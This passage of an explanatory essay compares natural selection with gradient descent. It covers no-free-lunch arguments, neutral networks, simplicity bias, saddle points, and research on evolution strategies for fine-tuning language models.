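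Ten of the features track how many characters the current line contains. Each responds to a range of counts, and the ranges overlap, so the combination of active features indicates the count. Together they trace a curve through the model's internal activity, with nearby counts at nearby points. The model represents the line's maximum width on a similar curve. Its attention heads, which carry information between tokens, rotate one curve against the other so that they line up when a certain number of characters remain. Several heads do this for different distances, and their combined output gives a good estimate of the space left. The model then combines this estimate with the length of the word it is about to produce.

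Gurnee and colleagues tested their account by altering activity in the original model. When they erased the activity representing the character count, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the activity for 42 characters with the average activity for other counts, they could change whether the model broke the line. They also used their account to find character sequences that disrupt the counting, much as an optical illusion disrupts sight.

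These tests are good evidence that the mechanism produces the behavior. But character count is easy to look for, because researchers can measure it directly in the text. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and is harder to apply to ideas without an obvious scale. An informal follow-up, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, tested several openly available models and found that size alone did not determine how well they placed line breaks.

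In much smaller models, researchers have traced some mechanisms almost connection by connection. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained networks on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. One network needed only 12 components and 9 connections to close quoted text with the correct quotation mark, single or double. It still did the task when the researchers disabled everything else, and did it badly when they disabled only those components.

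Another of these networks had to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sat inside another list. It estimated the depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. This works for short lists, but in a long list the extra text dilutes the average. The researchers predicted from this mechanism that the network would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability failed on them too. A programmer would probably have counted the brackets, but gradient descent found a shortcut that worked for most of the training text.

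### What the slope leaves out

The gradient is exact only for the current batch and the current parameter values. In the one-parameter example, the slope was −16, so raising *w* by 0.8 would have reduced the squared error by 12.8, to 3.2, if the slope had stayed constant. The error fell only to 5.76 because the slope became less steep along the way. The slope at *w* = 1 was also the same for learning rates of 0.05 and 0.3, so the slope alone could not be used to predict that the larger step would increase the error.

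Where the slope is zero, the update rule changes nothing. Suppose both parameters in the two-parameter network start at 0. The output is 0 and the squared error is 36. Changing either parameter alone has no effect while the other is 0, so both slopes are zero and gradient descent leaves them at 0. Setting *a* to 1 and *b* to 3 would give the right answer, but the zero slopes give no direction towards those values. Engineers avoid this particular problem by starting networks from random values. Whether large networks get stuck elsewhere depends on the shape of their error landscapes.

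Even a training run that is going well can suddenly get worse. The loss of K2-Horizon's largest model jumped at several points, and the team returned to earlier saved copies. To make this easy, it saved a copy about every 250 steps, and it used a separate program to watch the loss for trouble. Gradient descent cannot look ahead or go back by itself. At every step, it uses only the slope at the current point and, with an optimiser such as AdamW, an average of earlier slopes.

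## Why do blind searches find anything in so vast a space?

Natural selection and gradient descent can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible designs. A gene of 1,000 DNA letters has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁰². For sequences as long as the human genome, the count has about 1.8 billion digits. Following local improvements works only if they tend to lead to further improvements, and a well-known theorem seems to show no general reason to expect this.

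### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready published the "no free lunch" theorem for search in 1997. It concerns a finite set of designs and a finite set of possible scores, where an objective gives every design a score. All searches that never examine the same design twice perform equally well when averaged over all possible objectives.

Suppose there are three designs, A, B and C, and each scores 0 or 1, which makes eight possible objectives. A search can examine two designs and succeeds if it finds a 1. Whether it examines A and then B, or uses A's score to choose between B and C, it succeeds on six of the eight objectives. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the example that, averaged over all possible objectives, a search that always moves to a worse neighbour does as well as one that always moves to a better neighbour.

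Choosing an objective at random from all the possible ones is the same as drawing each design's score independently, so the scores already seen carry no information about the next one. Häggström (2007), in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled deck laid face down, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

William Dembski, an American advocate of intelligent design, used the theorem against evolution in his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*. He argued that picking genomes at random would never produce a complex animal, and that by the theorem no other search would do better on average. He concluded that natural selection could succeed only if the fitness landscape already suited it. Dembski called this the displacement problem, because the complexity moves from the organism to the landscape, and he held that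 the only known source of that complexity is intelligence.

Häggström accepts that evolution would fail on a landscape drawn at random from all possible ones. On such a landscape, neighbouring genomes would have unrelated fitnesses, so changing one letter of a healthy animal's DNA would be as bad as replacing its whole genome with a random one. Real landscapes instead have a property Häggström calls clustering, meaning that similar genomes tend to have similar fitness. *There's plenty of time for evolution* (Wilf and Ewens, 2010) cites an estimate that each newborn human carries 100 to 200 new mutations, and most newborns are healthy. Häggström attributes clustering to the general tendency of similar causes to have similar effects. This leaves open why physics and chemistry are so regular, but that is a separate question from whether natural selection works.

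Other critics gave weaker replies. The biologist Allen Orr, for example, argued that the theorem does not apply to fitness landscapes that change over time, but Häggström points out that Wolpert and Macready proved a version for that case too. In *Evolution's Logic of Credulity*, Dembski accused Orr and Darwinians generally of confusing what is conceivable with what is realistically possible.

Clustering removes Dembski's general objection, but it does not show that a particular search will succeed. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that all searches perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely objectives exactly when every reshuffling of scores among the designs gives another objective in the set. They report that few sets meet this condition and that practical problems are unlikely to. However, Wolpert warns that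 the uneven distribution of real problems does not by itself justify any particular search. A search does well when it is "aligned" with the problems it meets, and the better the alignment, the better it does, so we need to know what structure suits a search that takes small steps.

### Was there enough time?

The worry about vast spaces is older than the theorem. Mathematicians, engineers and biologists debated it at a 1966 symposium at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia. Murray Eden, an engineer, noted that a protein chain of 250 units, each one of 20 kinds, has about 10³²⁵ possible forms, and estimated that at most 10⁵² protein molecules had ever existed. The mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger objected that random changes to a computer program almost always stop it from working, and saw no reason why genomes should be different.

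Wilf and Ewens use a guessing game to address the argument that evolution has had too little time. A player tries to guess an unknown word of *L* letters from an alphabet of *K*. If one wrong letter means guessing the whole word again, the average number of rounds is *K*ᴸ. If the player keeps each correct letter and guesses again only at the others, the number grows roughly as *K* log *L*.

With a four-letter alphabet, the average numbers of rounds are:

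| Length of word | Starting again each time | Keeping correct letters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 6.9 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 10.7 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 18.5 |

The last column grows slowly because every round corrects about a quarter of the remaining wrong letters. A word with 100 wrong letters has about 75 after one round, 56 after two, and 1 after 16. Going from 10 letters to 100 therefore adds only about eight rounds.

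The weasel program also kept partial successes, but Wilf and Ewens tried to choose realistic numbers. They let each of 20,000 genes stand for a letter and set *K* to 40, based on an estimate that each gene gets 250 new mutations per year across the population and that one in 10,000 of these is beneficial. Replacing all 20,000 genes with better versions then takes about 390 rounds, or 414 with a constant that their estimate leaves out.

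Each round represents a year, so this estimate is unrealistically fast. Wilf and Ewens acknowledge that many beneficial mutations disappear by chance. If only 2% survive, as with mutations that have a 1% advantage, *K* rises from 40 to 2,000 and the total to about 21,000 years. The model also leaves out competition between mutations and the thousands of generations each successful mutation needs to spread.

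A more serious idealisation is that every correct letter helps, regardless of the others. In Arthur's stricter case, where the letters must be found in order, Wilf and Ewens's original values give about 780,000 rounds. This is much slower, but still takes far fewer rounds than *K*ᴸ, which has more than 32,000 digits. The argument from time therefore fails if there is even one route on which every step is an improvement, though neither calculation shows that such a route exists.

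### Many genotypes for one result

Routes are easier to find in biology partly because many different genotypes (genetic sequences) produce the same result. RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, folds into shapes that help determine what it does. RNA strands of 30 letters have about 3 million possible folding patterns, according to *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022). There are 4³⁰ sequences of that length, so on average nearly 400 billion sequences fold into each pattern.

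Genotypes of equal fitness form a neutral network if single mutations connect them. A population can drift through this network without becoming less fit. Each 30-letter sequence has 90 neighbours that differ from it by one letter, and these neighbours change as the population drifts. A beneficial mutation that was several steps away may then be one step away. *A Family of Fitness Landscapes Modeled through Gene Regulatory Networks* links neutral networks to "epochal" evolution, in which long periods without improvement separate sudden advances.

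This redundancy also weakens Schützenberger's analogy. Most computer programs break easily when changed, but a genome can tolerate many changes. Different three-letter DNA sequences can specify the same amino acid, so some mutations leave the protein unchanged.

The size of the space is therefore a poor guide to how long a search will take. *Evolutionary Dynamics in a Simple Model of Self-Assembly* (2011) tested this by simulating genomes that encode square tiles, which stick together to form larger shapes. Lengthening the genome to 72 bits made the search space more than 14 orders of magnitude larger, but with the best mutation rates, the time to find a large shape rose at most tenfold.

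An eye evolves through selection on useful intermediate stages, like those in Nilsson and Pelger's sequence, not through drift alone. Neutral networks help by giving a population more places from which to find the next useful step.

### Saddles and connected solutions

A neural network can also produce the same result with many different parameter settings. The earlier network with two parameters, *a* and *b*, outputs 2*ab* when its input is 2, so any pair with *ab* = 3 gives the correct output of 6. These pairs, which include 1 and 3, 1.5 and 2, and 3 and 1, lie along a continuous curve.

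Gradient descent could not move this network away from *a* = *b* = 0, where both slopes are zero and the squared error is 36. But raising both parameters to 0.1 reduces the error to 35.76, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount increases it to 36.24. Mathematicians call such a point a saddle point because the surface curves down in some directions and up in others, like a mountain pass. A small random push is usually enough for gradient descent to find a way down.

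Saddles should greatly outnumber true traps in a large network. At a trap, the loss must curve upwards in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, a flat point with 10 directions would be a trap about once in 1,000 cases, and one with 1,000 directions about once in 10³⁰¹. Real curvatures are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. In experiments on small networks published in 2014, Yann Dauphin and colleagues found that flat points with a higher loss also had a larger share of directions leading down, which suggests that traps are rare except where the loss is already low. Saddles can still slow training, because the slopes around them are shallow.

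Evolution may do less well. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* discusses mathematical models of complex landscapes that have many local peaks and even more saddles. It infers that an evolving population is likely to end up on a local peak rather than the highest one.

Extra parameters can also connect solutions that would otherwise be separate. In the two-parameter network, *a* and *b* can both be positive or both negative. Moving from one set of solutions to the other means passing through *ab* = 0, where the output is wrong. A second path with parameters *c* and *d* makes the output 2(*ab* + *cd*). The output can then stay at 6 as *ab* falls from 3 to 0, because *cd* can rise from 0 to 3. The signs of *a* and *b* can then change, and *ab* can rise again while *cd* falls, with the output still at 6.

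In 2018, two research groups, led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler, found similar connections in much larger networks. They trained image-recognition networks separately and found curved paths between their parameter settings along which the loss stayed low. Training therefore only has to reach some part of a large region of good settings, rather than one special setting.

### Why simple outcomes come up so often

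A network can fit its training data by memorising it. Networks can even learn images with randomly assigned labels, where there is no rule to discover. A network with many parameters has countless settings that fit its training data but fail on new data, yet training usually finds settings that work on both. Part of the explanation seems to be simplicity bias, the tendency of random changes to genes or weights to produce simple outcomes far more often than complex ones.

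Johnston and colleagues explain the idea with another typing monkey. To type a particular string of 1,000 digits, the monkey has to get every digit right. But if a computer runs what it types as a program, the monkey can produce the 1,000-digit string 0101… by typing a 21-character instruction to print "01" 500 times. Outcomes with short instructions therefore come up much more often than outcomes that need long ones. A genome similarly works as a set of instructions for growing an organism, and there are usually many ways to write a simple instruction within a longer genome.

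The mathematical version is an upper limit on the probability *P* that a random input produces a given output:

*P* ≤ 2^(−*aK* − *b*)

Here *K* measures the output's complexity, roughly the length of its shortest description, and *a* and *b* are constants for the system. If *a* is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit.

Johnston and colleagues tested whether this bias affects evolution by simulating tiles that assemble into shapes. They gave the highest fitness to all 13,079,255 shapes made of 16 tiles. Only 17 of these have the two highest kinds of symmetry, but they made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the simulated populations. Selection could not have caused their high share, since all the 16-tile shapes were equally fit. Symmetric shapes arose far more often because they need fewer distinct instructions.

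Similar patterns appear in nature. Simple and symmetric arrangements were much more common among 34,287 known protein complexes than among all possible arrangements. For RNA strands of 30 letters, a database of natural molecules contained only 17,603 of the roughly 3 million possible folding patterns. The folding patterns that random sequences produced most often also tended to be the most common in the database, with a correlation of 0.71. These comparisons are less conclusive than the simulation, because natural molecules have long histories of selection and databases are not random samples of nature.

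Evidence is harder to find at the scale of whole bodies. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports simplicity bias in Dawkins's "biomorphs", branching figures that a computer draws from a few simulated genes, but notes that data on real development are much scarcer. Johnston and colleagues expect the bias to be weak in traits that depend on many genes, where a population already contains plenty of variation.

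*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) looks for the same bias in neural networks. The network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two layers of 40 units and an output of 0 or 1. Seven such inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network could represent nearly all of them. The researchers drew up to 10 billion random settings of the parameters, without training, and counted how often each function appeared.

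Some functions appeared very often, and all of these were simple. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never appear twice. A formula that fitted the counts implies that the most common function has a probability of about 1%, and that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is an extrapolation, since 10 billion samples can directly reveal only about ten orders of magnitude. A larger network showed a similar link between probability and simplicity in the ways it labelled 1,000 photographs.

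This suggests that a network generalises well because most of the settings that fit the data represent simple rules, and the world contains many simple rules. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that stochastic gradient descent picks among these settings more or less evenly. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tested how far that assumption can explain the success of gradient descent, using small image-recognition networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. Random guessing would take far too long to find settings that fit hundreds of images, so the paper used a method from statistical physics to estimate how well a typical setting that fits them performs on new images.

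In one network, a typical setting that fitted all 30 handwritten training digits recognised 28.5% of new digits, compared with 10% for guessing. Gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 training digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%, so the gap shrank from about 30 percentage points to 13.5. It also shrank in most of the other comparisons, although in one network it grew when the training set increased from 300 to 600 digits. Simplicity bias therefore accounts for much of the networks' success, but gradient descent improves accuracy further, especially when data are scarce. These were small networks of an unusual kind, and the results may not apply to language models.

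There is also evidence that weakening the bias does harm. Pakman and colleagues cite 2025 work by Mingard and others in which networks pushed into a "chaotic" regime had a weaker simplicity bias and generalised less well. But a simplicity bias does not always help. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the simple rule that each unit applies to its total with rules learned for particular tasks. On images, the best learned rules were almost identical to the standard ones. On tables of data and several other kinds of task, rules that favoured more complex functions did better. The no-free-lunch theorem predicts this, since a bias helps only on problems that match it.

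### What remains hard

Computer scientists distinguish between problems whose difficulty grows polynomially with their size *n*, as a fixed power such as *n*² or *n*³, and problems whose difficulty grows exponentially, such as 2ⁿ. As *n* increases, exponential problems soon become too hard for any practical search. Researchers have applied this distinction to evolution in several ways.

*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) models evolution without rewards for partial progress. In its basic model, a new function gives no advantage until a DNA sequence comes within a certain distance of an ideal one. Until then, the sequence drifts. Suppose a sequence of 100 letters has 10 wrong ones. The next mutation has a 90% chance of spoiling a correct letter, but only a 3.3% chance of correcting a wrong one, because it must hit one of the 10 wrong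 letters and change it to the right one of three alternatives. Drift therefore tends to carry the sequence away from the ideal until about three quarters of its letters are wrong, when the two chances are equal.

If the target region does not extend that far, the expected waiting time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even if the search starts only a few steps outside the region. Recombination shortens the wait by at most a factor proportional to the length, so the wait still grows exponentially.

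Chatterjee and colleagues propose that evolution avoids this problem by repeatedly starting again from something close to the target. A cell might keep making spare copies of a gene that already does a similar job. If a 1,000-letter copy is two letters away from a useful new sequence, its next two mutations will be the right ones about once in 4.5 million attempts. That many attempts is feasible for a large population of bacteria, and the number needed grows only polynomially with the sequence's length.

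The biologist Claus Wilke (2014), in *A critique of Chatterjee et al*, called their arguments trivial and perhaps tautological. He has a point, since we would expect a search to take long when selection doesn't guide it. The calculation does show why the supply of nearly suitable old parts matters so much when an innovation lacks useful intermediate stages, though not how often real innovations lack them.

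In 2009 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked more broadly which kinds of behaviour can evolve in polynomial time. In his theory of evolvability, an organism follows a rule that turns facts about its surroundings into a response, and fitness measures how often this response matches that of an ideal rule. Each generation can test only a polynomial number of mutants, in a polynomial number of situations. A class of rules is evolvable if selection can get close to any ideal rule in the class within a polynomial number of generations.

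Valiant showed that when all combinations of conditions are equally common, rules such as "respond if conditions 2, 5 and 7 all hold" are evolvable, but rules such as "respond if an odd number of conditions 2, 5 and 7 hold" are not. For the odd-number rule, a mutant that takes account of only conditions 2 and 5 gives the ideal response exactly half the time, so selection cannot favour it over a mutant that uses none of the right conditions. With 100 possible conditions, there are about 10³⁰ odd-number rules. The theory assumes a fixed ideal and selection that depends only on average performance, so it does not rule out a route that first evolves some other useful ability.

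Even a landscape that rewards every step can be hard to climb. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, studied the NK model, in which each of *N* genes has a fitness contribution that depends on *K* others. He proved that when *K* is 2 or more, there are landscapes where every uphill path from some starting points is exponentially long. A population starting there could keep improving without ever reaching even a local peak. He also found single-peaked landscapes where a short path to the top always exists, but a population under ordinary selection is likely to take a much longer one.

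Kaznatcheev showed that no evolutionary process, even one that sometimes goes downhill, can quickly reach a local peak on every NK landscape with *K* = 2. The proof relies on a standard but unproven assumption that some problems of finding a local optimum have no polynomial-time solution. All these results concern the worst landscapes of a given type and assume that the landscape does not change.

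Other landscapes are easy. A mutation may help when paired with one version of another gene and harm when paired with a different version, which biologists call sign epistasis. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) shows that if these reversals link the genes in a branching pattern without loops, evolution reaches a local peak in few moves, whichever improvements it takes. Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, suggests where hard landscapes might occur in nature, from single genes to organisms for which learning is costly, but regards how common they are as an open empirical question. On a hard landscape, a population may keep adapting indefinitely even if its environment doesn't change.

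## Are the two searches mathematically alike, and which is faster?

Natural selection has no way of calculating slopes, but a population can still move in roughly the direction a slope would indicate. The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande showed this in 1979 by extending the breeder's equation from one trait to many:

Δ*z* = *G* ∇ ln *W*

Here Δ*z* is the change in the population's average traits over one generation, and *W* is average fitness. The gradient ∇ ln *W* lists how steeply the logarithm of average fitness rises as each trait's average increases. *G* is a table of how much genetic variation each trait has and how far traits vary together for genetic reasons.

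Suppose that, in suitable units, the lengths of wolves' front and hind legs each have a genetic variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, because most genes that lengthen one pair also lengthen the other. If fitness rises with the length of both pairs, with a slope of 0.1 for each, both lengthen by 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.18. If longer front legs and shorter hind legs are favored, the slopes are 0.1 and −0.1, so front legs lengthen by only 0.02 and hind legs shorten by the same amount. The slope is equally steep in both cases, but the second change is nine times slower because few wolves combine longer front legs with shorter hind legs. If only front-leg length affects fitness, hind legs still lengthen by 0.08, so the population gains fitness but doesn't follow the steepest path.

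*G* corresponds to the learning rate in gradient descent, although the population's genetics sets it. The equation requires that the traits follow a bell curve, that *G* stay roughly constant over the period in question, and that an animal's fitness not depend on how common its type is. Without that last condition, selection can reduce average fitness, as it did among the enzyme-producing bacteria. Lande's equation describes a few measurable traits and leaves out drift, so it does not show that evolution follows a gradient through the space of all genomes.

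### Random changes that average out to gradient descent

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proved a closer match between the two searches for neural networks. Its evolutionary search has a single network and never calculates a gradient. Each round adds a small random number to every parameter, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The search keeps the change if the loss falls, and keeps it with probability e^(−βΔ*U*) if the loss rises by Δ*U*. A larger β makes the search less likely to keep a change that raises the loss.

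The proof relies on every random change being exactly as likely as its opposite. Suppose a change raises the loss by 0.01, its opposite lowers the loss by 0.01, and β is 10. The search always keeps the change that lowers the loss but keeps the one that raises it only about 90% of the time, so on average it drifts slightly downhill. The steeper the slope, the larger the imbalance. Averaged over many runs from the same starting point, the parameters follow gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. If the search rejects every increase in loss, the average movement is still straight downhill, but its speed no longer depends on the steepness.

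The match is exact only as σ approaches zero, although Whitelam and colleagues also observed it in simulations with changes of ordinary size. The match applies only to the simplest kind of evolutionary search. Methods that let population members exchange information, or that alter the network's structure, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

The average also leaves out a lot of noise. In the strictest version, each round moves the network downhill by about 0.4σ on average, but it also moves every parameter randomly by about 0.7σ. In a network with a billion parameters, the random movement adds up to about 22,000σ per round, or 56,000 times the downhill movement, so a single run would look like a random walk with a very slight downhill tendency.

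*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) starts from a population genetics model by John Gillespie and Allen Orr. In that model, selection is strong and mutations are rare, so each mutation spreads or disappears before the next one arises. The matching algorithm tests random changes separately and adopts the best. The paper proves that as the number of candidates grows without limit, the chosen change approaches a step of stochastic gradient descent, provided that the loss is smooth, its slope is not zero and the steps are very small.

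This result is less surprising than it sounds, because a search that tries every direction will find the steepest one. With a realistic number of candidates, a random search has almost no chance of finding it. By the formula Kucharavy and colleagues give, when there are 100 parameters, only about one random direction in 10³¹ lies within 30 degrees of the gradient.

Even so, they trained a network of 9,854 parameters to recognise handwritten digits with only 20 candidates per step. It passed 60% accuracy after 800 steps, compared with 10% for guessing, although gradient descent routinely exceeds 98% on this task. They suggest that a search doesn't need to find one particular direction, because the steps of stochastic gradient descent also vary widely in direction. When they computed gradients from different batches of four images, the directions were most often about 80 degrees apart.

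### What a random direction is worth

The cosine of the angle between a direction and the gradient measures how useful the direction is. It is 1 for a direction along the gradient and 0 for one at right angles to it. In a space with *d* parameters, the squared cosines between the gradient and any *d* mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1, so a random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/*d* and a typical cosine of about 1/√*d*. For a billion parameters, this is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, so a random direction is typically within two thousandths of a degree of a right angle to the gradient.

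If the loss surface is a perfectly round bowl, gradient descent with the right learning rate reaches the bottom in one step. Suppose a blind search instead picks a random line through its current position and moves to the lowest point on that line. Each move removes, on average, 1/*d* of the remaining loss, where *d* is the number of parameters. After *d* moves, about 37% of the loss remains.

A search can do better by combining the results of many random changes into an estimate of the gradient:

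*ĝ* = (1/*N*σ) Σ *f*(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Here θ is the list of current parameters, *f* is the loss, and each εᵢ is a list of *d* random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The search runs the network with *N* slightly altered sets of parameters and weights each alteration by the resulting loss. It usually subtracts the average loss from each loss before weighting, so only the differences in loss between the altered networks count.

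For small σ, the estimate is correct on average but has a very high variance. Suppose the loss depends only on the first parameter, with slope *g*. An alteration then changes the loss by *g*σε₁, where ε₁ is its first random number, and adds *g*ε₁ε to the sum before averaging. The first entry, *g*ε₁², averages *g* and the other *d* − 1 entries average zero, which are the correct values. But each of those other entries has a typical size of *g*, so together their errors have a length of about *g*√*d*. Averaging over *N* alterations shrinks this to about *g*√(*d*/*N*), which is larger than the true gradient until *N* reaches about *d*.

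Each run of a network gives only one number, the loss, so estimating the gradient from losses alone takes about a billion runs for a model with a billion parameters. Backpropagation finds the exact gradient with roughly the compute of three runs.

In *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (2017), Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny proved that methods using random directions usually need at most about *d* times as many steps as ordinary gradient methods. Their proof concerns convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys, and the loss of a neural network is not convex. The factor of *d* is also an upper limit, so a search might do much better on a loss with a helpful structure.

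### How fast selection can gather information

Natural selection has a similar bottleneck, because an animal's whole genome gets a single result, its number of surviving offspring. The physicist David MacKay estimated the consequences in his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. In his model, a genome has *G* genes, each in a good or a bad state, and fitness is the number of good ones. Every generation the population doubles, and then the less fit half dies.

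An asexual population gains at most about one bit of information per generation, equivalent to setting one gene correctly. This is because each genome survives or dies as a whole, and selecting half of the offspring amounts to one yes-or-no decision.

With sexual reproduction, a population can gain on the order of √*G* bits per generation, where *G* is the number of genes. Suppose there are 10,000 genes, each with an even chance of being in the good state, and an animal's fitness is its number of good genes. The average fitness is then 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half of the population averages about 5,040, and so will its offspring. Recombination then mixes the genes, which restores much of the variation for the next generation. With 100 million genes, the gain would be about 4,000 in one generation.

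MacKay's model makes assumptions that favour sexual populations. Every gene contributes equally and independently, recombination shuffles genes freely, the population is large enough not to lose good versions of genes by chance, and the least fit individuals are always the ones that die. In nature, genes interact, neighbouring genes tend to be inherited together, and many deaths have nothing to do with genes. Even under the model's assumptions, a population gains far fewer than *G* bits per generation.

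### Evolution strategies on language models

If the worst case were typical, random changes would be hopeless for training language models. Researchers have tested this with evolution strategies, which make copies of a network with all the parameters randomly altered, score the copies and combine the alterations according to their scores. In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used the estimator above to train networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Those networks were thousands of times smaller than current language models, and other researchers generally expected larger networks to need too many copies to be practical.

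Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, instead used 30 copies per step to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning means further training of a model that has already been through pre-training. The task, Countdown, is to combine given numbers into a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the method with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt against the others in its group, much as the K2 Team's did. The percentages of problems solved were:

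| Model | Before fine-tuning | GRPO (better of two settings) | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Every method evaluated the same total number of training examples. Evolution strategies usually needed less than a fifth as many examples as reinforcement learning to reach the same accuracy.

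However, this doesn't show that random changes can outdo an exact gradient, because reinforcement learning also has to estimate the slope of the average reward from a limited number of random attempts, even though it uses backpropagation. That estimate is also very noisy when the reward arrives only at the end of a long answer.

The advantage over GRPO did not replicate. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same algorithm with 30 copies on two smaller models and four tasks. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. The gap was usually no more than three or four percentage points, but for a Llama model on Countdown the scores were 37.6% to 15.2%.

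For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, Abdi and colleagues obtained 53.0% with evolution strategies and 56.4% with GRPO. Both scores are higher than those Qiu and colleagues reported, but the difference is much larger for GRPO. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how well GRPO was set up, although the evaluations may also have differed. Evolution strategies successfully trained the models in both papers, which one would not expect from the worst-case argument.

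Abdi and colleagues also found that as evolution strategies trained the Qwen model on Countdown, its score on an unrelated test of common sense fell by about 10% from its best level, and kept falling after progress on Countdown had stopped. GRPO caused no such decline. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the parameters about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the forgetting to overfitting to the small training set rather than to this movement. With suitable settings, its models largely kept their other abilities.

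Evolution strategies also don't need the stored intermediate results that backpropagation uses, so a computer can test more copies of a model at once. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) built each alteration to a table of weights from two short lists of random numbers, which saves memory and makes training about 100 times faster with large populations. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-parameter model RWKV-7 reached 35% with their method and 23% with GRPO, given the same hardware and time. RWKV-7 suits their method particularly well because it needs little memory per copy. On Qwen models, the two methods performed similarly.

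Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that these simplified alterations add only 0.098% to the variance of the estimates for a table 4,096 numbers wide, if the loss is close to a straight slope. They also halved the number of runs needed per alteration. With the same training time, their version did significantly better than the original in 11 of 14 tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and significantly worse in none.

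Thirty copies are not always needed. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that earlier work had succeeded with a single pair when the score was the ordinary prediction loss, which changes a little with every alteration. With pass-or-fail rewards, the copies in a small group may all get the same score, and the group is then as useless as the groups of attempts that the K2 Team discarded. How the scores are rescaled can make this worse. Qiu and colleagues rescale them as the K2 Team does, so if there are only two copies and their rewards differ, the rescaled scores are always +1 and −1, whether the difference was 0.01 or 1.

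### Why thirty copies can be enough

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) investigates why the method works at all. Its calculation agrees with the worst-case argument about the direction of each step. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the sideways movement is √(7 × 10⁹/30) ≈ 15,000 times the useful movement. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), which the paper cites, found that the total distance the parameters travel is within a few percent of the prediction for a random walk.

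Sideways movement only does harm if it changes the model's score. On a straight slope, moving at right angles to the gradient changes nothing. On a curved landscape, it costs on average

(α²/2*N*) × (total curvature)

where α is the step size and the total curvature adds up how sharply the score bends downwards in every direction. The number of parameters does not appear in this cost. If all 7 billion directions were sharply curved, the cost would swamp the useful movement. If nearly all of them are flat, the model can drift a long way along them without its score falling. Once *N* is large enough to make the cost small, more copies bring little further benefit. When Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles, the improvement per step levelled off at about 30 copies.

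This also explains the paradox in their title. For much of the training, all 30 altered copies performed worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving. If the original scores 70 and three copies score 61, 60 and 59, the copies' scores still show which alterations did the least harm. Subtracting the copies' average score removes the shared drop, and the remaining differences indicate the slope. With smaller alterations, some copies scored higher than the original, but training was slower because the score is jagged at very small scales and the differences were mostly noise.

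Dailey and colleagues also tried moving towards only the best of the 30 copies. The model improved, but less than when they combined all 30. Kucharavy and colleagues had argued that combining alterations is unnecessary and perhaps harmful, because good directions are often at right angles to one another. Their network had fewer than 10,000 parameters, and the result may not carry over to models where each alteration is nearly all noise.

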